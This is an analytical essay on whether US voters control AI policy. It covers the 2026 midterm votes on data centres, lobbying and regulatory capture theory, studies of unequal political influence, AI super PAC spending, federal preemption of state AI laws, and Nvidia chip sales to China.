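Better information may not correct politicians' misjudgments of public opinion. In an experiment published in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11 percent did so, and their estimates afterwards were no more accurate than those of other legislators. Politicians may also doubt that opinions on policy matter much in elections. In *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior*, Jack Lucas and colleagues reported that politicians in 11 countries saw policy as a weaker influence on people's votes than citizens did.

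These studies weren't about AI, so they can't show whether politicians underestimate concern about it. But they weaken the inference that a government racing against its voters' wishes must be serving its own interests. Its leaders may believe that most voters support the race, or that those who oppose it will vote on other issues.

### What voters said on 3 November

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, became a national issue in about a year. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local votes on them for the whole year, but by November there were at least 50.

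*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their congressional vote, another 33 percent said they were a "major" factor, and 76 percent said they would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks have long shared an exit poll, so the two reports may rest on the same interviews.

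Voters ranked other concerns higher. In exit polls published by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

In an NBC poll in October, a much smaller share of voters, 3 percent, named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Reason, a libertarian magazine, discussed that result the day after the election. Both NBC results can be right, because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. The share who chose a candidate because of data centres is probably between 3 and 23 percent, though neither question measured it directly.

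The exit poll figure may also include people who would have voted the same way anyway. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people wanted to express opposition to Donald Trump. A lifelong Democrat could tell one pollster that data centres were crucial and another that she was voting against Trump, but she would have voted Democratic without either reason.

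Bundling is easy to see among Republicans. Most of them told the exit pollsters that they opposed a new data centre in their area, yet CBS News found that they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described by its researchers in Talking Points Memo (2026), 52 percent of Republicans opposed a local data centre. If 90 of every 100 Republicans stayed with their party, at least 42 of those 100 both opposed a local data centre and voted Republican. They may well have been satisfied with this trade-off, since they got the party they preferred on immigration or taxes.

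### Did data centres change who won?

The Democrats won the midterms heavily. With some states still counting, The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) reported that they had 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), they also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where their candidates had taken a hard line on data centres.

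In 2025, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new data centre permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. She won the election.

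Abbott's reversal is good evidence that elections can influence a leader before anyone votes. Why he lost is less clear. Voters may have doubted a promise that the state had already failed to carry out. But Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, who had also changed his position, lost the race for an open Senate seat on the same day. So many Republicans lost across the country that Abbott might have lost even if Texas had no data centres.

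Two other Republican defeats raise the same difficulty. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's campaign called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and Brown won by 50 percent to 45.1, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In southern New Jersey, Jeff Van Drew had supported a data centre in his congressional district and taken donations from its investors, though he later withdrew his public support. He won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026. That 20-point swing is large, but the Democrats also spent $1.5 million on the contest, and estimating the data centre's effect would require comparing the swing with those in similar districts without a disputed data centre.

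More broadly, opponents of data centres in the August survey preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25, and they still leaned towards the Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. The causation may partly run the other way, since people who disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he had praised them loudly.

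By contrast, Reason noted that Democrats who made data centres prominent in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that the advertisements failed, because candidates in difficult contests may be more willing to try a new message. Reason suggested that so many Republicans had turned against data centres that Democrats found it hard to stand out by opposing them.

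If Reason is right, counting the votes that changed sides would understate how much public opinion mattered. When both candidates adopt the majority's position, the issue no longer decides who wins, because opinion has already influenced what each promises. Abbott's pause on permits would then be a better measure of voters' power than his defeat, although Texas went on issuing permits, which shows that a promise can have little effect.

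Data centres probably had a modest overall effect on who won. Trump's approval rating was 38 percent in the exit poll, most voters thought the war with Iran was a mistake, and more than twice as many voters said their finances had got worse as said they had improved. A president's party would expect to lose seats under those conditions even if data centres had not been an issue.

### Forty-one votes on data centres alone

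Local ballot measures avoid bundling, since voters can oppose a data centre without changing parties. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 such measures on the ballot on 3 November. Voters sided with limits in 40 of them.

| What voters did | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, often only on large facilities | 12 |
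| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a voter-approval requirement or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected a binding proposal that would have helped data centres | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a proposed review requirement | 1 |

News reports gave several other totals. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) used Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, which counted at least 50 measures. Voters had decided 47 of them, 46 in favour of limits. These figures differ from the smaller total only because they include six measures decided before November, all for limits, and three due for a vote in December.

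WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) also gave a total of 47, but for measures on ballots nationwide, with two results still unsettled. The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026) cited a count of at least 45 on election day from the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says its tracker includes advisory questions and agreements with developers, but Ballotpedia's does too, so this doesn't explain the difference. The better figure for 3 November alone is 41. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms it and reports that officials had counted all 41.

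Ohio accounted for 21 of the measures. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the unofficial results, most of which were not close. Granville banned data centres with 82 percent of the vote, and Trenton banned large ones with 80 percent. Grove City had one of the narrowest results, with 54.6 percent voting to require a citywide vote on any very large development. At least in these places, the opposition that pollsters found held up through a campaign and a binding vote.

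The places weren't a random sample, because residents usually have to collect signatures to get a measure onto the ballot, and they are more likely to succeed where a project is unpopular. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them, so a habit of voting against anything unfamiliar doesn't explain the results.

Some voters also removed the officials responsible. In Piqua, Ohio, the city commission approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025. A year later, voters recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, with at least 70 percent in favour of each recall. In Urbana, 73 percent voted to recall the mayor. Piqua's commissioners may have misjudged local opinion, known it but assumed that nobody would act on it, or thought that the project was good for the city.

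Other ballot measures that day show that voters' choice of candidates does not reveal their views on every issue. Javaid (2026) reported in *From data centers to abortion* that Ohio, Nevada and North Carolina passed stricter voter ID laws, which Republicans generally favour, in a very good year for Democrats. Ohioans chose a Democratic senator and governor, but they also tightened the rules on voting and blocked data centres in 18 communities.

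Voters can also judge an issue separately when they elect an official who handles only that issue. Besley and Coate (2003) found that American states with elected utility regulators had policies more favourable to consumers than states where politicians appointed them. Georgia elects its regulators, and in November 2025 voters there removed two Republican regulators after the main electricity company had raised monthly bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 for a typical household, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). If a governor had appointed those regulators, voters could have punished them only by voting against the governor.

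### What the opposition was about

The speed of this change is some evidence that elections can control technology policy. Data centres went from a minor issue to a reason for dismissing a mayor in about a year, without a disaster to draw attention to them. Opponents also had to overcome well-funded support for the industry in some states. If a similar number of people came to care as much about AI safety, politicians who now ignore their constituents' wish for binding rules would have reason to worry.

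But most opponents of data centres objected for reasons other than the danger of advanced AI. In the August survey, people explained their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, of which fear of losing control of AI would be only a part.

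Money came up more in journalists' reporting from Ohio than in this survey. WVXU linked the votes to electricity bills, and people in several communities said they were already making hard choices about what they could afford. The magazine Reason also considered electricity prices voters' main concern. The survey's wording may explain some of this difference, since a person can worry that a data centre's demand for power threatens both the environment and their household budget. In both the survey and the reporting, people mostly objected to effects they could see or feel near their homes.

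Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI interpreted the results more broadly, saying that data centres represented voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. Angela Huffman, who helped to organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said that she had no objection to AI in general. Some voters probably held each view, but the survey suggests that more shared Huffman's.

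A company can remove a local objection without making its AI any safer. Suppose a data centre would cost each household in a town $200 a year in higher bills and inconvenience. If the company builds its own power supply and pays each household $300, the town comes out ahead and may vote for the data centre, but the models trained there are as likely to cause a catastrophe as before. After the November election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge about transparency, community investment and pressure on local power and water supplies. The pledge could win over many of the people who voted against data centres, but it doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI.

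Harwood, North Dakota, was the one exception among the 41, and the campaign there centred on local benefits. The town has about 800 residents, and about three-quarters of its voters rejected a measure that would have required extra review of industrial projects. A councilman warned that if it passed, the company building a data centre there might try to remove its site from the town, which could lose the tax revenue. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce also opposed the measure. Michael Swartz, who led and funded the campaign for it, said the official ballot wording would have persuaded even him to vote no.

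### How far a local vote reaches

A town can decide what companies build on its land, but companies can often build somewhere else. Many of the new rules are also narrow or temporary. According to National Law Review, several apply only to facilities that use more than a certain amount of power, typically 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. State law often protects approved projects, and in Ohio most projects that have permits or are under construction will go ahead. Existing data centres may even become more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to build, so restrictions that voters intended as a setback for the industry could benefit companies that already have plenty of computing power.

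Local authorities can also keep a question away from voters. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March 2026 that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. That same month, the city council of Mason, Michigan, repealed a data centre ordinance when residents collected signatures for a vote on it. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass the ordinance again at its next meeting, but waiting for the vote would have suspended it for months.

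Statewide measures would leave companies fewer places to go. In Ohio, campaigners for a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 2026 to put it on that year's ballot. No statewide vote took place in November, and the group Conserve Ohio is now aiming for 2027. Headlines about states banning data centres were wrong, including that of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which was about towns and cities in those states.

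If enough places refused data centres, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and the race might slow. Those refusals might also move the work to another country. No town can set safety tests for frontier AI, limit what a company trains in a data centre elsewhere, or negotiate with China. The United States has no national referendum that would let voters decide those questions separately from other issues, so the decisions fall to the president and Congress.

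Trump had called for more data centres throughout the campaign and said that communities which refused them would end up "backwards and poor", but he wasn't on the ballot. Voters could punish him only through his party's candidates, some of whom had spent months distancing themselves from him on the issue. Days after the election, according to Talking Points Memo, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. Any bill the new Congress passes will need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. He remains in office until January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from another term, so voters have no further chance to remove him.

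## Organised interests and unequal influence over policy

Most voters give AI policy little thought between elections, but the companies that build AI and supply its chips employ people to work on it every day. These companies can influence a decision long before it becomes an election issue and keep working on it after voters have stopped paying attention.

### Why five firms can outweigh millions of households

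In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually organises more easily than a large one, even when the large group has more to gain in total.

Suppose an AI safety law would cost five firms $2 billion each and spare 130 million American households an expected loss of $100 each. The households would gain $13 billion in total, more than the $10 billion the firms would lose, so the law is worth passing. Suppose also that a $50 million lobbying campaign changes the chance of passage by 10 percentage points. That change is worth $200 million to each firm, so any one of them would be willing to pay for the whole campaign.

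The households could fund an equally large campaign by giving 38 cents each, and each would get an expected benefit of $10. But a household that gives $20 on its own pays for only one part in 2.5 million of the campaign, which raises its expected benefit by less than a thousandth of a cent. If the law passes, the household benefits whether or not it gave. Each therefore has reason to wait for the others to pay.

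Olson thought that large groups mostly overcome this problem by offering members something that outsiders don't get, such as legal help from a trade union. He gave less weight to people who donate because they care about a cause, though many people support environmental groups for this reason. A few rich patrons can also fund a cause on everyone else's behalf, as happened with AI safety in 2026.

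George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. A government can give industries subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Politicians get votes and money in return. One of Stigler's examples was American aviation, where the regulator had admitted no new major airlines since 1938.

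Regulatory capture in AI could produce weak rules, or rules so expensive to follow that only the largest developers can comply. A company's support for or opposition to a safety law is therefore poor evidence of whether the law would serve the public.

### What a contribution can buy

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put a price on political influence in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a model of tariffs. Organised groups tell a politician how much they will contribute for each policy he might choose. He then picks the policy with the highest value of

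G = C + a × W.

C stands for the contributions, W for the welfare of the whole population, and a for the weight he gives to a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions.

The safety law in the example would gain households $13 billion and cost firms $10 billion, so it raises welfare by $3 billion. To block it, the firms must offer more than a × $3 billion, and they would pay up to $10 billion, so they succeed unless a is above about 3.3. If the households had a lobby too, they would offer up to $13 billion, and the law would pass whatever the value of a. In the model, policy suffers because only some groups have a lobby, whereas lobbies cancel each other out when everyone has one.

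American politicians seem to value welfare far more than this example requires. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American trade barriers and estimated that the government put about 98 percent of the weight on welfare, so *a* is roughly 50. At that value, the firms would have to offer about $150 billion to block the law, far more than any industry contributes.

But lobbyists can also change how a politician believes a law would affect public welfare. If they persuade him that the law would let China overtake the United States, and that this would cost Americans more than $3 billion, he will block it even without a donation. This influence is harder for voters to detect than a donation, because he may sincerely believe that he is protecting them.

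### Gilens and Page on who gets their way

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the influence of ordinary Americans, affluent Americans and organised interest groups in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

They used people in the middle of the income distribution to represent average citizens, and people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten Americans, to represent the affluent. They also recorded where 43 powerful interest groups stood on each proposal and calculated the balance between supporters and opponents.

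The table shows how strongly policy change was associated with the preferences of each group. A higher number means a closer association.

| Whose preferences | Each group on its own | All three considered together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's analysis of US policy, average citizens seem to have a lot of influence when their preferences are considered alone, but that influence almost disappears once the analysis includes affluent citizens and organised interest groups. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence and usually got what they wanted only when the affluent wanted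 it too. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, which Gilens and Page had not said.

### Do the rich really win?

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data and found that most middle-income people and most affluent people took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals (89.6 percent). On those proposals, it makes no practical difference which group politicians listen to. Of the other 185, affluent people got their way on 98 and middle-income people on 87, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 22 years, that gap of 11 amounts to about one policy every two years.

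However, 67 of the middle's 87 victories were cases where it opposed a change and the change was not adopted. Most proposals fail in Washington, regardless of who opposes them. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the affluent favoured, compared with 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured. This is relevant to a technology race that is already under way, because voters who want to slow it need a new law, while its supporters only have to block that law.

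Bashir (2015) questioned the 0.03 estimate because the preferences of average and affluent citizens are so similar that their effects are hard to separate. He created artificial data with the same degree of similarity, in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent. In over 20 percent of trials, Gilens and Page's method still estimated that average citizens had almost no influence. Even so, the published result was more likely if average citizens really had almost no influence. Bashir estimated that a true value of 0.41 was about 40 percent as likely to produce that result as a true value of 0.03.

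Bashir also pointed out that all three groups together explained less than 10 percent of the variation in outcomes. When neither the middle nor the affluent wanted a change, the government still made it 23 percent of the time.

Scholars also dispute whether it matters if people get the policies they want only because the affluent want them too. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the data, and that only about 20 outcomes would have changed if the middle had been as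 successful as the affluent in those cases.

Gilens's point matters even if Enns is right about past outcomes, because people who get their way only because the affluent agree with them have no protection when the affluent stop agreeing. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes cared less about putting AI safety first, which suggests that this could happen with AI.

### A statistical trap

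Gilens had also tried to separate the groups by studying only policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found that this can hide the influence of poorer people. The invented figures below show how, assuming equal numbers of each kind of policy.

| Support among the poor | Share adopted when the rich were keener | Share adopted when the poor were keener | Share of all policies adopted |
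| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | no such policies | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | no such policies | 30% | 30% |

Within each kind of policy, the government adopts a larger share of the policies that more poor people support. In the last column, the share is always 30 percent regardless of support among the poor, as if the government ignored them. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because policies that the rich prefer pass more often and tend to have less support among the poor.

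Enns simulated 1,000 sets of data in which rich and poor had equal influence. Gilens's method typically gave the poor a score of −0.01 and the rich 0.49, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 it had given with the real data. Gilens's result could therefore have appeared even if politicians listened equally to both.

The corrected method doesn't show that the poor influenced policy, because it still estimated some influence for them when Enns simulated a government that listened only to the rich. He concluded that the data can't show which income group politicians follow. When he treated the public as one group, both public opinion and business groups were clearly associated with policy, but he couldn't tell which association was stronger.

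It is also unclear whether policies that the rich prefer pass more easily because the rich prefer them. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Even if the higher support among the affluent made the cut more likely, most of them did not want it. Enns suggests that billionaires, large companies or politicians themselves may be the ones who benefit.

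None of these studies measures the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. We can infer little from such families about someone who can give $25 million to a political group.

Enns's critique therefore makes it hard to claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but it leaves room for the claim that rich Americans have more. His interviewer in the blog exchange *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires* (2026) suggested that people had always understood "politicians listen to rich people" as a comparison. There is broader agreement that the positions of organised interests matter, which Enns found, as did Gilens and Page.

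### Who influences foreign policy?

Governments treat a technology race partly as foreign policy, where voters may have less influence than they do over domestic policy. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page compared what American officials, business leaders, labour leaders, experts and the public told pollsters between 1974 and 2002. The views of internationally oriented business leaders best predicted those of officials. Experts' views were the next best predictor, although business may have influenced the experts. Labour leaders had a smaller effect, and the public had considerably less influence than business.

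The study measured officials' opinions, not their actions. Officials and business leaders also often have similar educations and careers, so they could reach the same view independently. The study is therefore better evidence that officials think like business leaders than that business leaders persuaded them. Either explanation would be a problem for voters if officials disagreed with them.

### Lobbying and the veto of SB 1047

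Meta reported to Congress that it spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. These amounts are an imprecise measure of influence over AI safety, because Meta also lobbies on privacy and child protection, and the totals exclude advertising, campaign money and state-level lobbying.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies' power to decide which questions policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine control over information. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Their answers are a useful list of what to look for, but they don't show how often these methods work.

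California's SB 1047 shows how much can depend on one official, in this case the governor. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, applied mainly to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked the governor to sign it.

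The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He said that it regulated models based on their size and cost even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. These are serious objections, and Newsom could have held them without any lobbying. But a governor is a veto point, a single person who can stop a change in policy, so opponents who had lost in both houses needed to persuade only him.

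It is uncertain whether Newsom defied public opinion by vetoing the bill. In polls by the AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, support among Californians rose from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll that found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Each sponsor described the bill in a way that produced the result it wanted, and many respondents had probably never heard of the bill before. The votes in the legislature are better evidence that it had broad support. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

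### Campaign money in 2026

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the group $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. Public First wants stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million himself.

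Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit. Olson's argument does not predict that the side with the more diffuse benefits would spend more. Rich patrons can explain the higher spending, and so can the interests of an AI company that might gain if its competitors had to follow rules like its own.

Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. That figure leaves out state elections, which may explain some of the difference. The amounts were large for a single issue but modest by the standards of that election. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

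The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour, but he lost. The side that spent less won, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to call the result a victory of money over public opinion. Still, other legislators may have noticed that writing an AI law can attract an expensive campaign against them.

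In the general election, Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham than any other candidate in a competitive contest, but she lost to Annie Andrews. Graham was a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, where Republicans normally win easily. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan put the group's spending on the race at $4.8 million, and NDTV Profit put it at more than $4.1 million.

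### Why win rates are misleading

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won (85 percent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent). Two of Leading the Future's contests were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported these totals.

The difference is weak evidence of how effective the money was, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in seats that they were almost certain to win. If, for example, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 percent chance without its help and the other eight had even chances, about 42 would have won anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

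A donor may support a safe candidate to get a hearing once the candidate is in office. The results so far are mixed. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, says much as it does that federal laws should protect American innovation and competitiveness, but he may have held this view before the money arrived. Byron Donalds, for whom the group spent over $2 million in the Florida governor's election, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

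Leading the Future needs fewer allies in Congress than Public First does, because blocking a bill takes less support than passing one. Either house can reject a bill, the president can veto it, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will have 56 senators in the new Congress, so even if all of them supported an AI safety law, at least four Republicans would have to join them.

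Spending can also provoke opposition. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. By October, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### From the Senate to the White House

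Technology companies have long wanted a federal law that overrides state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear.

Five months later, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress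 for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March 2026, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as already in conflict with federal rules.

Colorado shows that a federal challenge can affect a state law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notifying people when companies use AI. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. Elected legislators approved the change, so voters can hold them responsible, but voters can't easily tell how much the lawsuits influenced the result.

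The industry didn't win everywhere, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked for a veto. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA reasonably argues that following many different sets of rules is expensive. Its estimate that a federal override of state AI laws would save the government about $600 billion through 2035 is much weaker, because almost all of that is extra tax revenue it assumes faster AI adoption would bring.

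Whether a federal override weakens regulation depends on what replaces the state rules, since a strict national law could protect people in all 50 states. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on the largest AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after the Democrats won the midterms, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

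The election seems to have changed the most promising bill within weeks, which is some evidence of democratic accountability. But companies that lose a vote in Congress can still seek help from the president, a federal agency, the courts or a governor. Voters who want to protect state laws have to follow all of these, and many of the decisions never appear on a ballot.

### Selling chips to the rival

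In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but still powerful enough to train advanced AI models. If the government raced only because it feared China, it should be reluctant to let China buy chips that could help it catch up.

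Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. The Pentagon now lists two of the buyers as Chinese military companies: Tencent, which could buy 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, which could buy 75,000. Neither Nvidia nor AMD had delivered any approved chips by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of what the government was willing to allow than of how much China gained.

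The administration had its own reasons for allowing chip sales to China. Trump said that the sales would support American jobs, that the government would receive 25 percent of the revenue and that Nvidia's most advanced chips would remain off limits. Officials also argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would buy less from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. On this view, a ban would help China build a chip industry that the United States could not control.

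The argument about dependence could make the sales consistent with rivalry. It is plausible over many years, but in the meantime the chips would give Chinese developers more computing power. It also doesn't explain very well why the department approved companies tied to suppliers of China's military. The government could have traded the chips for Chinese restraint on AI, much as one country pays another to keep the peace in Jackson and Morelli's model. But Trump did not include a Chinese promise to slow down among his reasons for the sales.

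Commercial interests explain more of the pattern than fear of China does. AI companies and their suppliers can earn more if they face fewer rules at home and can sell more abroad. Fear of China is a reason for fewer rules at home, but it is a reason to sell abroad only if the dependence argument is right. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, argues that the largest AI companies also profit from contests within societies, whichever side is winning. One such contest is between people who write public comments with AI and officials who use AI to read them. A company that sold chips to both the United States and China would be in a similar position.

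The timing doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the decision, since Trump may have wanted the revenue anyway. But his closeness to Huang is well documented. When Huang resigned in November 2026 over a personal scandal that raised security concerns, Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him, which they did 11 days after he left.

On 16 November, however, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties in Congress also want stricter export controls in the annual defence bill. Nvidia's influence evidently helped open the market, but it may not be enough to keep it open.

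### When developers ask to slow down

The AI industry has competing political interests. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, which Amodei publicly opposed. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, and many of his employees objected. Amodei and Marc Andreessen gave money to opposing sides in the midterms.

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development and cooperation between countries. Altman said he agreed. An Anthropic researcher resigned the same month, warning that AI could kill all humans.

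Like a state in the race game, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, because its competitors would take its business. To slow down together, companies would need either a common limit enforced by a government or an agreement among themselves that competition law allows.

Stigler's theory suggests that companies already ahead might have a self-interested reason to welcome a slower pace, because it would make it harder for others to catch up. One way to judge their motives is to see whether they support limits that would restrict them more than their competitors, such as a cap on the most powerful models. Resignations are more convincing evidence of sincerity, because a researcher who leaves gives up a salary and has no market position to protect.

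These divisions complicate the idea that the government races because AI companies have captured it. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading developers were asking for a slower pace, and Trump opposed this. The companies may have influenced his views earlier, when they warned about China and asked for fewer rules. Investors and chip suppliers may also have different interests from developers. But if the developers mean what they now say, their lobbying can't fully explain why the government is still unwilling to slow the race.

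## Secrecy and the knowledge voters lack

Officials and developers often learn about a dangerous technology long before voters do, and they decide how much to tell the public. Voters may not know how large the risk is or what their own government and its rival are doing.

A voter might oppose a weapon if it carried more than a 5 percent chance of disaster. If she thinks the chance is 1 percent and a secret estimate puts it at 10 percent, she will support the weapon. If she knows the risk but not that her government has started building the weapon, she can't vote against those responsible at the next election. If she knows both, but officials have told her that a rival has nearly finished its own, she may accept a danger she would otherwise refuse.

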